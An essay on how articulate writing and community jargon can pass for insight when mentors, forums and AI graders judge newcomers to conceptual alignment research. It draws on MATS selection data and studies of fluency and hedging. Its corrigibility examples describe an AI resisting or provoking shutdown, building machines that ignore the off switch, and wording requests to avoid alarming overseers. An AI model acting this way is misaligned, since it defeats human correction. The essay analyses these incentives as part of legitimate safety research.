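# Articulate Writing Mistaken for Insight in Judging Newcomers to Conceptual Alignment Research

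## What mentors and forums read when they judge a newcomer

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and accept correction when they go wrong. Much of this work consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, measure how it behaves, change something and measure again. Conceptual alignment research relies instead on definitions, arguments and theoretical models, with few or no experiments to check them. Its output is mostly prose, sometimes with mathematics. Newcomers, who have little or no track record in the field, have few ways to show ability at this work except by writing. Mentors and forum readers therefore judge them mostly on their writing, and can mistake good prose for a good idea.

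One question in the field is the shutdown problem. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagined an AI system that always picks the action it expects to score highest on its utility function, a measure of value, and whose programmers have a button that switches it off. For almost any utility function, the system scores higher by staying on, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers add a large reward for being off, the system has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction, and set five conditions. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They found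 no utility function that met all five. Nayebi (2026) restated the same conditions in a workshop paper, so people are still working on the problem.

### Why a weak idea can last

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how other people evaluate it. In some work a number should go up, and everyone can see whether it did. Ordinary science, in which he includes mathematics, has experiments and proofs. For conceptual research, he writes, people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way much weaker. In practice, a single paper can mix mathematics with conceptual research. Anyone with the training can check the theorems in *Corrigibility* line by line, but no proof settles whether its five conditions capture what people want from a corrigible system, and Soares and colleagues said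 they were not yet sure.

Somebody can expose a weak experimental claim by rerunning the experiment. To refute a weak conceptual claim, a reader has to work out what it asserts, find a case where it fails and write that up, and the author can still claim to have meant something else. Few people will do this for a stranger's post, so a weak idea can easily go unanswered for months, during which it looks much like one that nobody can refute.

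Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise the worry more generally, about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Physicists could recover from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Belief in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, gave way after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, people might discover an error by releasing a dangerous system. The paper is concerned with AI agents that do alignment research and with safety assessments, not fellowship applications, but it also predicts undetected errors in human work on these tasks. The alignment researcher Lermen, in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, draws a similar complaint from a 2023 essay by Nate Soares, that the field has no process for verifying what good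 ideas or progress look like.

Experts with a rubric and enough time can apparently grade an argument without knowing the right answer to the question, but someone skimming a forum has neither. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk, and rated the arguments with a detailed rubric. Where two or more people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other well compared with how AI models agreed with people. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and since there were only 2,140 ratings in total, fewer than half the arguments can have had a second rater. For a set of about fifty arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them together for seven or eight hours, or roughly nine minutes per argument.

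### Applications, forum posts and research plans

The most detailed evidence on selection comes from MATS, a fellowship of about twelve weeks in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS says it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. A successful applicant for winter 2027 gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and, most importantly, a mentor.

For that round MATS asked everyone for two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who got through then answered questions from individual streams, each a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows. Applicants to the empirical track had to pass one or two standardised assessments before the stream questions. Applicants to every other track, including Theory, went straight to those questions, and some streams wanted a longer research proposal. So writing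 probably counts for more with a would-be conceptual researcher than with an engineer, at least until the interview. Mentors also can't simply disregard the prose, because MATS asks in its description of the Theory track for people who can write clearly about abstract ideas and ideally document hard formal work "in written output we can read".

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant who won a place for autumn 2026 describes answering 14 questions for nine streams, which took about 4,500 words and 20 to 25 hours. Eight streams declined. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, offered an interview, and the applicant thought the essay was the main reason. This is one person's impression, and the essay proposed experiments, so the account is weak evidence of how a purely conceptual proposal would have fared.

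Forum posts have a wider readership and lower stakes, at least at first. Alignment researchers publish and argue on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where users vote posts up or down. A newcomer can win approval there, and perhaps a comment from somebody established. But MATS tells prospective applicants that blog posts can help demonstrate research ability and recommends both sites for feedback, so a mentor may later count a well-received post as evidence, even though the people who voted for it spent only a few minutes on it.

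Newcomers write research plans and reports later, once they are in a program. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Their first readers are MATS's research managers and their mentor, who normally meets them for at least an hour a week. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months of funded work, which depends on a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and about 80 per cent of those who apply get it. Prose should mislead less here, since a mentor who doubts a paragraph can ask about it at their next meeting. But the finished write-up also goes to AI companies and academic venues, where most readers have never met the author.

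### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Until 2026, each MATS stream read its own applications. The summer 2026 cohort, MATS 10.0, was the first with a central review. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, describes the process. About 2,200 applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose their tracks. An AI grader (a language model that scores applications against written criteria) then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum. AI graders scored the remaining applicants on more detailed rubrics, and about 600 people then chose particular streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. About 120 people received offers, and about 63 more went on a waiting list.

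So for most applicants, the only reader that mattered was a language model. Its scoring criteria are public only for the empirical track. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that research skills made up half of that track's composite score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, or 7 per cent of the whole score. The analysis gives no such formula for Theory applicants.

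It does test whether the composite predicted which applicants would be ranked, meaning placed on at least one stream's list. AUC is the chance that a random ranked applicant has a higher score than a random unranked one, with 0.5 no better than a coin toss. It was 0.82 over the whole empirical pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the streams. Much of the higher figure arises because the composite determined who reached the streams, so low scorers hardly ever had the chance to appear on a list.

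Even the lower figure reflects what mentors rewarded rather than research quality. The 10.0 fellows had barely started when the analysis appeared in May 2026, and their mentors had not yet evaluated them. For three earlier cohorts, application data accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, which are also opinions.

The unsigned pages are also the only source for the AI grading. MATS's own page for the cohort, *Summer 2026*, confirms 120 fellows and a multi-stage process that might include interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples, but it does not mention an AI grader. MATS's account of the winter 2027 round puts central evaluations before any mentor reads an application, which fits the analysis but does not specify who or what does the evaluating. For people applying to do conceptual work, the analysis is decent evidence about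 the order of the stages but rather poor evidence about what got anyone through them.

Those applicants may also find fewer mentors in their own area than before. Under a post in which Lermen asked whether MATS fellows had become weaker, one commenter informally counted five mentors listed under "Agency" in the latest round, of whom only two, Ngo and Richardson, worked on what agency is. The commenter remembered six mentors in roughly that area in an early cohort, probably 3.0, when the program was smaller. For autumn 2026, the Theory track listed about eight streams, several of them heavily mathematical or partly experimental. The summer cohort before it had 100 mentors in all. A decline is plausible, but nobody in that exchange gave the total number of mentors in each cohort, which is needed to calculate the area's share.

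### An insight and a well-written paragraph

An insight is a claim, distinction or argument that changes what a competent reader believes or does next, and that would still do so if restated in plain words. Articulateness is how easily the writing reads, how well it handles the field's vocabulary and how confident it sounds. The two often go together, because people who have thought something through tend to explain it better. But writing can have one without the other, as in these two invented passages on corrigibility. The first is the kind of paragraph a language model will now write on request.

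> Corrigibility is less a constraint on an agent than a structural feature of its relationship with its overseers. Approaches that treat shutdown as an isolated behaviour miss this deeper picture. A robust solution must build deference into the agent's model of itself, so that openness to correction flows from an understanding of its own fallibility and remains stable as its capabilities grow.

> So say you fix it so the AI gets the same score if it's turned off or not, so it doesn't care. OK but then it also doesn't care if the off switch works?? Like if it's building some other machine, and making that machine stop when you press the button is a bit more work, it won't do the work, because it gets the same score anyway. So you stopped it fighting the button, but it also won't bother to keep the button working.

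In plain words, the polished passage means that an AI system should accept correction because it knows it might be wrong, and should keep accepting it as it becomes more capable. Hardly anyone in the field would disagree. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they would ideally want such a system and that nobody was close to formalising one. The passage rules out no particular design, no observation or counterexample would count against it, and accepting it gives a reader no reason to do anything differently.

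The clumsy passage contains a theorem from *Corrigibility*. Soares and colleagues examined a variation on a proposal by one of their co-authors, Stuart Armstrong, to make the agent indifferent to the button. Write U_N for the agent's ordinary utility function, U_S for one that rewards a safe shutdown, and a for the action it takes before anyone decides about the button. The agent then maximises

- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
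- U_S + f(a), if somebody does, where f(a) = E(U_N, given no press and a) − E(U_S, given a press and a).

E is the expected value. The correction f(a) makes the agent's expected score after a press equal to what it would have been without one, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

The problem arises when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues used the example of heavy machinery that runs on software the agent writes. The numbers here are made up. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, so it leaves the agent with 99 units of ordinary value, compared with 100 for software that ignores the button. After a press, machines that obey score 0 on U_S and machines that don't score −1,000. The correction is 99 − 0 = 99 for machines that obey and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 for machines that don't. The agent therefore ends up with 99 or 100 whether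 or not anybody presses the button, and it prefers the machines that ignore the button. A harsher penalty doesn't change this preference, because the correction grows by the same amount.

The clumsy passage meets the definition of an insight, because somebody who had favoured indifference as a solution now has to repair it or look elsewhere. The passage is also wrong in an identifiable place, since Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure it describes, although the resulting agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. An expert could write "not in Armstrong's version" in the margin and the discussion would move forward. It is hard to think of a comparable note on the polished passage, though asking its author for an example would soon expose the problem.

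A hurried reader can misjudge this pair by crediting the polished passage with an idea it doesn't contain, or by missing the idea in the clumsy one. The second error has other causes, such as impatience with bad grammar, and needs different remedies. Articulate writing invites the first error, which does harm even when no better applicant loses out. A mentor may spend a summer finding out that the proposal contained no real idea, and other people may cite the post.

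## How fluent prose and a confident tone raise the score of the content

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, lists earlier experiments in which people who found something easier to process thought it more likely to be true, felt more confident and liked it more. The polished paragraph on corrigibility has much the same effect on its reader. Each sentence follows smoothly from the one before, so the reader never gets stuck, which is a large part of feeling that one understands.

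The feeling of having understood a text is often a fair guide. *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) describes an experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which undergraduates read original and improved versions of scientific abstracts. The better prose helped students understand more and made them more confident that they had understood. The feeling misleads when a text is easy to read because it says little.

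It is harder to judge whether a research proposal is promising than whether it reads well, so readers may answer the easier question instead. The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick call this attribute substitution, and Oppenheimer thinks people do it when they judge an author's intelligence. Readers with a good impression of a text also tend to give it higher marks for rigour, originality and evidence, which is the halo effect.

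Oppenheimer also tested whether ease of reading by itself changes what people think of an author. He gave 51 Stanford undergraduates the same application essay in either a normal font or an ugly italic one, with the instructions in the matching font so that nobody would blame the author for the choice. On a seven-point scale, students rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 in the normal font and 4.04 in the ugly one. In another experiment, he printed an essay on a printer that was running out of toner. The 27 students rated the author of the faint copy as more intelligent, 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that they could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

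The toner result comes from only 27 students, so it should be treated with some caution. If it holds, it suggests that a mentor who notices an applicant is writing in a second language has a reason to make allowances, but a mentor reading a well-written application has no similar cue to lower the score to offset the effect of the prose.

### Human graders and better prose

Feld and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on expert readers. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand and had two professional editors spend about six hours on each. Thirty economists, all with PhDs and experience as referees, then each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version. No economist saw both versions of a paper, and only six guessed that the project was about writing.

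The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale. Editing raised their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference from about 59 to 67 per cent, and their estimate of its chance of appearing in a good journal from 33 to 37 per cent. Most of the gain seems to have come from papers that were originally badly written. For the better-written half, Feld and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero, although the difference between the halves could also be due to chance.

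Some of this credit may have been deserved. The editors had no training in economics and the students checked that their meaning had survived, so the research itself stayed the same. But the editors rearranged introductions and made sure each abstract gave the question, method and main findings. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on a paper, and in that time could easily have missed a result in the original that was obvious in the edited version. An older experiment found the opposite effect: Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in 1980, and experts rated the easier versions lower. Feld and colleagues had more papers, better editors and whole texts, so their result deserves more weight. It comes from one discipline and from quick reading, though forum posts, and probably many applications, are also read quickly.

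In *Writing Matters*, better prose helped real research. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) tested whether good prose could make up for missing content. They wrote two answers to an exam question on economic globalisation. One was eloquent but only described globalisation in general terms and did not answer the question. The other answered every part and cited sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 university students each marked one of the answers out of 100, first without a rubric and then with a rubric that gave only 10 points for writing mechanics.

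Education students, most of them new teachers, preferred the eloquent essay, giving it an average of 68 with the rubric, against 58.5 for the correct one. Business students gave the two essays nearly the same mark with the rubric, 58.4 and 59.2, and without it they favoured the correct essay by 73 to 68. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that surface features swayed raters in general, but their averages support this only for the education students.

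In the paper's most striking result, raters gave the eloquent essay, which cited no sources, an average of 8.65 out of 15 points for support and citation of sources, almost as much as the 9.29 they gave the essay that did cite sources. Those points probably came from the essay's general impression, although some raters may have been rewarding "support" in a loose sense. The exact figure is doubtful because its table counts 287 gradings of an essay that only 156 people marked, and the paper does not explain the difference.

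The rubric did not help much either. Marks became more scattered once raters used it, with the standard deviation rising from 10–13 points to 14–15. The raters had no training with this rubric, so the result is a warning about using rubrics without training and doesn't show that rubrics fail. Rezaei and Lovorn also point out that they chose an extreme case, since students who know the subject usually write better as well.

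### The Dr. Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that style can pass for substance used a spoken lecture. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", give an amusing and meaningless lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. According to a forum post, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, he spoke to groups of 11, 11 and 33 professionals. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, recounts that they rated him very favourably and that nine said they had read his publications. Naftulin and his co-authors suggested that satisfied students may only think they have learned.

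Critics of the original Dr. Fox study objected that it had no comparison group, that its yes-or-no questionnaire invited agreement, and that the organisers had presented the speaker as a world expert. Most importantly, nobody had asked the audience whether they had learned anything. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to several groups of students to address these objections. They reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, dropped the flattering introduction and tried the film on a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but when asked whether they had learned anything from him, almost all said no.

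The students had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled about its content, and whether their answers reflected their enjoyment or their judgment of the content depended on the question they were asked. Similarly, a mentor who asks "is this a strong application?" may reach a different answer from one who asks "what did I learn from it?"

A follow-up experiment varied the content and the delivery separately. According to Discover magazine, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-question test on it. They learned more when the lecture had more content, and also when the delivery was lively. But their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. If reading works the same way, fluency misleads readers most when all the applicants write well, because the overall impression no longer separates those with ideas from those without. It is very uncertain whether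 reading does work this way, since the experiment tested students watching lectures.

### Long words lower the score

Ornate prose, though, can lower a reader's opinion of the writer. Oppenheimer surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86 per cent admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took six personal statements from applicants to graduate programs in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus. He also made versions with only a third of the words replaced. Seventy-one students each read one extract and decided whether to admit its author, on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered versions −2.1.

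Oppenheimer found the same pattern with other texts. Readers rated the author of a sociology abstract as more intelligent when its long words were replaced with shorter ones, 4.80 against 4.26 out of seven. Readers also preferred the simpler of two translations of Descartes, whether or not they knew Descartes was the author. But those who knew rated the author about 1.7 points higher than those who did not, roughly twice the effect of the simpler translation.

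The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports the difference in the first experiment as significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test statistic he prints corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. By ordinary two-sided tests, the results for the translations, the sociology abstract and the ugly font also miss that level or fall right at it. Four small experiments that all point the same way are still some evidence. They fit the account of fluency well, because long words make a text harder to read, and readers rate a text more highly when it is easy to read. Oppenheimer warns that specialists may be an exception, since they find their own field's technical terms easy.

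### AI graders mark down hedged papers

MATS now has language models read applications before any mentor does, so it matters whether style affects their judgments too. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested this in October 2026 on 504 papers from the 2026 round of ICLR, a major AI conference. They drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas and removed the authors' names. The language model Claude Opus 5 then wrote four versions of each paper. One imitated a native writer's English, one imitated a non-native writer's, one expressed more confidence and one expressed less. The researchers instructed the model to leave the scientific content, length and structure unchanged.

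The confidence versions differ in their use of hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", which weaken a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", which strengthen it. Where an original text says that a setup "depends on" two properties, the confident version has "rests on" and the hedged version "appears to rest on". The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the hedged versions had 13.6 and 0.7. So the confident versions stayed fairly close to what researchers normally write, while the hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals.

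Six models from different companies then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall mark from 1 to 10. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a mark above 4.5 as acceptance. The table shows the share of papers that got a higher mark in each version (the rest were ties) and the share that the model would have accepted in only one version.

| Reviewing model | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
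|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six models gave the confident version higher average marks, by between about 0.1 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.8 points (GLM 4.7). These differences were modest, but they mattered for papers near the threshold. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Gemini often changed its decision in both directions, and much of that is probably noise, since its marks for an identical paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Claude Sonnet's standard deviation was only 0.49, so its gap of 21.0 to 2.8 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

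Whether the style was native or non-native made little difference. The ratios ran from 0.9 to 1.3, and none was distinguishable from chance. The test could detect a preference, because when the researchers told the models to weigh linguistic style, GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often. All the rewrites were grammatical, so the experiment did not test how models treat applicants whose English contains errors.

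The paper's abstract says that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but its further experiments suggest that they mostly penalize hedging. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the marks from all three models tested. Removing boosters made a difference with only one of them, and adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered the marks. Compared with the original papers, the hedged versions did worse with all six models, but the confident versions did better with only two. Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored the originals higher than the confident versions. A newcomer therefore has more to gain from deleting hedges such as "perhaps" from an application than from adding boosters such as "clearly".

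Confident wording also had a halo effect, raising all six models' marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the evidence in the paper was the same. The native style raised only the mark for clarity, and only with four models.

A reviewer of an experimental paper can see the results, which should count for far more than the author's tone. One could still defend the models on the grounds that hedges carry information. An author who writes "appears to" is normally less sure than one who doesn't, and a reviewer who cannot rerun the experiments might reasonably take that into account. The content was also not perfectly constant, since the automatic check of whether a rewrite kept the facts of the original gave the hedged versions the lowest score, 0.895 out of 1. That score rose to 0.935 with the hedging and boosting words removed.

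It is unclear how large the penalty would be in a fellowship application. The papers tested were full-length, mostly experimental, and hedged more heavily than natural writing. The models are also no longer the newest, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues needed models whose training data ended before ICLR announced its decisions.

### When the doubt is part of the claim

If an experimental paper has a table showing that a method improved accuracy by three points over ten runs, readers can use the table to judge the claim, even if the author wrote only that the method "may improve accuracy." A conceptual argument has no such table, so its author can express uncertainty only in the prose. If Soares and colleagues had left out their doubt about the five conditions, every theorem in their paper would still be correct, but they would have claimed more than they knew.

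The clumsy passage about the off switch shows how the penalty for hedging could work against a good researcher. Suppose its author learns that the passage is wrong about Armstrong's own proposal and adds: "I think Armstrong's version avoids the problem, but it seems to make the AI take bad bets instead." The addition makes the passage more accurate and more useful, but a grader who marks down hedges would lower its score for "I think" and "seems".

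Whether AI graders would really do so is an open question. The hedges in the ICLR experiment were scattered through the text and didn't indicate where the doubt lay. A model might respond quite differently to a hedge that identifies the doubtful step. Some hedging does deserve a penalty. For example, the claim that deference "may in some sense" depend on self-understanding is too vague for anyone to show that it is wrong. A useful hedge identifies which step is uncertain and, ideally, what would settle it. A grader needs to know the subject to distinguish the two kinds, and can't do it by counting qualifying words.

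There is much less evidence on whether human judges also prefer a confident tone. Feld and colleagues' editors had instructions to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue" unless the sentence needed them, and economists preferred the edited versions. But this was one instruction among many, so its effect is unknown. Luu, writing about what makes blogs popular, has the impression that confident, unqualified statements attract readers, just as they help people get promoted at work. This is one writer's plausible hunch, and it concerns popularity, which is also what forum votes measure.

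Human readers may well be worse than the models at ignoring signs that a writer is using a second language. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Politzer-Ahles and co-authors found preliminary evidence that academics rate the same abstract lower when its English doesn't read like a native speaker's.

### Ratings inside MATS

MATS has ratings of the people conceptual researchers would be competing with, but no data on how those people's writing affected the ratings. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports how much of the variation in these ratings a single underlying factor explains. If the four ratings were uncorrelated, the largest factor would explain about 25 per cent. In four successive cohorts of 76 to 106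 fellows, it explained 62, 60, 66 and 69 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of around 0.5 between a typical pair of ratings.

MATS calls this a halo effect. It may be one, since it is not obvious why a fellow's commitment to the mission should correlate with technical skill. But strong researchers probably do know more, execute better and care more about the subject, in which case the ratings should correlate. Rezaei and Lovorn could identify a halo because their essay contained no citations, so any credit given for citations had to come from something else. The true levels of the qualities MATS mentors rated are unknown. One way to test for a halo would be to have different people rate different qualities. If one person's ratings of skill correlated with another's ratings of commitment as closely as when a single mentor gives both, the correlation would mostly reflect real differences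 between fellows. Mentors have also worked with their fellows for weeks, so any halo need not come from writing.

The research plans that fellows write during the program bear more directly on this question, because reviewers score a document. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those scores with mentors' overall ratings of the same people. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The scores were also almost uncorrelated with whether a fellow later published (−0.04 to 0.08).

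These numbers are low, even for research evaluation. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that two human reviewers' scores for the same grant proposals often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. In its test on 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994, language models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average. The best result, 0.33, came from a model that had read only the titles and summaries. By comparison, 0.23 would be unremarkable and 0.06 is poor. But with fewer than 100 fellows in each cohort, the apparent decline could easily be chance.

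Judging by these figures, a high score for a written plan does little to predict what a mentor will think of its author. Reviewers may have rewarded well-written plans while mentors rewarded good research, but the data are also compatible with other explanations. MATS suggests that the plan scores and mentor ratings may measure different real qualities, or that noise dominates. The scoring criteria also changed between cohorts, and everyone in the sample had already passed a selection process, which tends to shrink correlations.

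One result goes somewhat against the idea that good communicators win places on style. In its policy and governance tracks, MATS scores applicants on Analytical Communication instead of the technical execution it scores in the empirical track. These tracks are probably the closest to conceptual research for which figures exist, because their output is also mostly argument in prose. Streams ranked 32 of the 423 applicants in the sample. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives an AUC of 0.790 for Research Skills in predicting which applicants were ranked, and 0.664 for Analytical Communication. The commentary calls the two similar, but communication looks like a clearly weaker predictor. None of the 91 applicants with low Research Skills scores was ranked, compared with about seven expected if those scores made no difference. However, many of them may never have reached a stream.

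A separate work test based on a writing sample had an AUC of 0.533, hardly better than chance. Only 82 people took it, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.378 to 0.685, so the test could be useless or about as good as the communication score. Fluency could still have an effect, because the Research Skills score also comes from what applicants write about themselves, and a fluent description of a project may raise it.

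### Graham's case for writing that sounds good

So far good prose has appeared mainly as a source of error, but Graham (2025), an essayist and startup investor, argues in *Good Writing* that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. He says that when he rewrites an awkward sentence, he never accepts a less true version, so any change in the ideas has to be an improvement. He compares this to the way objects in a bin pack more tightly when the bin is shaken at random. He adds that smooth prose helps writers find their own mistakes, because they reread their work (in his case, some passages 50 or 100 times) and errors are easier to notice in prose that is easy to read. Finally, he thinks a good essay has the natural rhythm of a train of thought, so a sentence that sounds wrong is often a sign of muddled thinking.

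Graham's evidence is his own experience, but many writers would recognise it, and his claim does not contradict the experiments. He is describing which texts tend to be right, while Feld and colleagues measured what happens when the prose improves and the research doesn't. Good writers can have better ideas on average even if readers also give credit for prose that came from somewhere else. A mentor with two minutes per application therefore has good reason to give the writing some weight. But after the mentor has followed the argument and checked its steps, the prose should hardly count, because the mentor can now judge the ideas directly.

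Graham argues that well-written prose is more likely to be right, but he makes an exception for writing that reports ideas developed in some other way. A paper on an experiment can be badly written and still right because its ideas come from the experiment, and a textbook can be badly written because its author is only describing other people's ideas. At first sight, his argument suits conceptual researchers well, because they have no experiments and many of them work out what they think by writing. Their prose ought then to be a better guide to the quality of their ideas than an engineer's.

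A reader usually can't tell which kind of writing an application is. The polished paragraph on corrigibility reads as though its author were developing a thought, but it reports a hope that Soares and colleagues expressed in 2015. By Graham's exception, its style is no evidence of whether the author can develop ideas. Graham's mechanism also depends on the author doing the rewriting, rereading a passage 50 times and changing the idea along with the sentence. Editors polished the economics students' papers under instructions to leave the ideas alone, and the economists who read the papers had no way of knowing this.

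Graham also concedes that a liar can write beautifully, so he claims only that good-sounding writing is more likely to be "internally consistent", and that consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest. This concession matters a great deal in conceptual work, because an honest newcomer can reason consistently from a mistaken picture of how an AI system would behave, and there may be no experiment to correct it. He then adds that the ideas in clumsy writing are usually wrong too, which is a riskier claim for anyone selecting people to rely on. Of the 22 PhD students in Feld and colleagues' sample, only four were native English speakers, and six hours of editing improved the experts' opinion of their papers without improving the economics.

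## How community vocabulary passes for understanding

Oppenheimer found that long words lower a reader's opinion of the writer, but he warned that specialists may react differently to terms from their own field. An alignment researcher reads "corrigibility" as easily as "shutdown". "Corrigibility" also suggests the writer has read some of the literature, unlike a word from a thesaurus. A newcomer who has picked up the vocabulary can therefore get credit for it before anyone checks whether they understand it.

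To a competent user, a term of art is shorthand for a definition and for what people have since worked out about it. A researcher who hears that a design is corrigible can check it against the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set, and will remember that an agent indifferent to its own off switch may still build machines that ignore theirs. Anyone who has read a dozen posts can use the word in a grammatical sentence, because that only requires knowing that corrigibility is a good property an AI system can have or lack, and that designers want to preserve it as the system becomes more capable.

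### One word in three sentences

These sentences are invented, but any of them could appear in an application.

> Making the AI ask permission before each step doesn't make it corrigible. It still scores higher by staying on, so it has a reason to word its requests to avoid alarming anyone.

> We will keep the system corrigible as it becomes more capable by training it on an objective that preserves corrigibility.

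> The system is corrigible: operators told it to shut down 500 times during testing, and it complied every time.

The sentence about permission is a legitimate use of the term. The writer takes one of the conditions in the definition, that the system should have no incentive to prevent a shutdown, and applies it to a design the definition doesn't mention. The sentence describes a behaviour that somebody could look for, and a reader could raise a specific objection to it, for instance that the AI might not control the wording of its requests.

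The sentence about the training objective is empty. If the word is replaced with its meaning, the sentence becomes a proposal to make the system accept correction by training it on an objective that makes it accept correction. Nobody could object to this proposal or build anything from it.

The sentence about the tests reads best because it has a number in it, but it is wrong because shutting down on command is only one of the five conditions. A system could comply 500 times and still have an incentive to hide the problems that would lead its operators to give the command. In the author's defense, Soares and colleagues also used "corrigible" more loosely for a system that cooperates with correction, and the tests are some evidence of that. But a safety case built on the loose sense would miss the failure the conditions are meant to rule out.

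### Passwords and gurus

Yudkowsky (2007), who founded LessWrong and co-wrote *Corrigibility*, described the empty use of vocabulary in *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, long before the alignment field had much vocabulary of its own. He recalls being proud at nine of knowing that light was waves. Years later he spent three days thinking about the wave equation and realised he had never had any idea what physicists meant by "wave".

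In Yudkowsky's main example, a teacher asks why a metal plate beside a radiator feels warmer on the side facing away from the heat. A student who has heard the teacher talk about conduction, convection and radiant heat says, "because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky says this isn't a hypothesis, because it doesn't lead the student to expect anything in particular. The student is guessing which words will earn a gold star. Someone who applied the equation for heat conduction would expect the near side to be warmer, notice that conduction alone doesn't explain why it isn't, and start taking measurements.

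Yudkowsky's test is whether the words change what the speaker expects to observe. In conceptual research there is often nothing to observe yet, so the nearest equivalent is probably whether the term helps its user reach a conclusion about a case they haven't seen discussed. The sentence about asking permission passes this adapted test. Yudkowsky also points out that a student who says "I don't know" has no chance of a gold star. An applicant who doesn't know whether their proposal is corrigible has much the same reason to write something about corrigibility anyway.

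A commenter under Yudkowsky's post offers a more innocent interpretation. People learn language by copying phrases, so a student who repeats an unexplained word may be at an early stage of learning it. This seems right, and a good reason not to hold an empty sentence against a newcomer. But the sentence still doesn't deserve any credit, because a mentor can't tell from it whether the writer is on the way to understanding the word or has stopped at repeating it.

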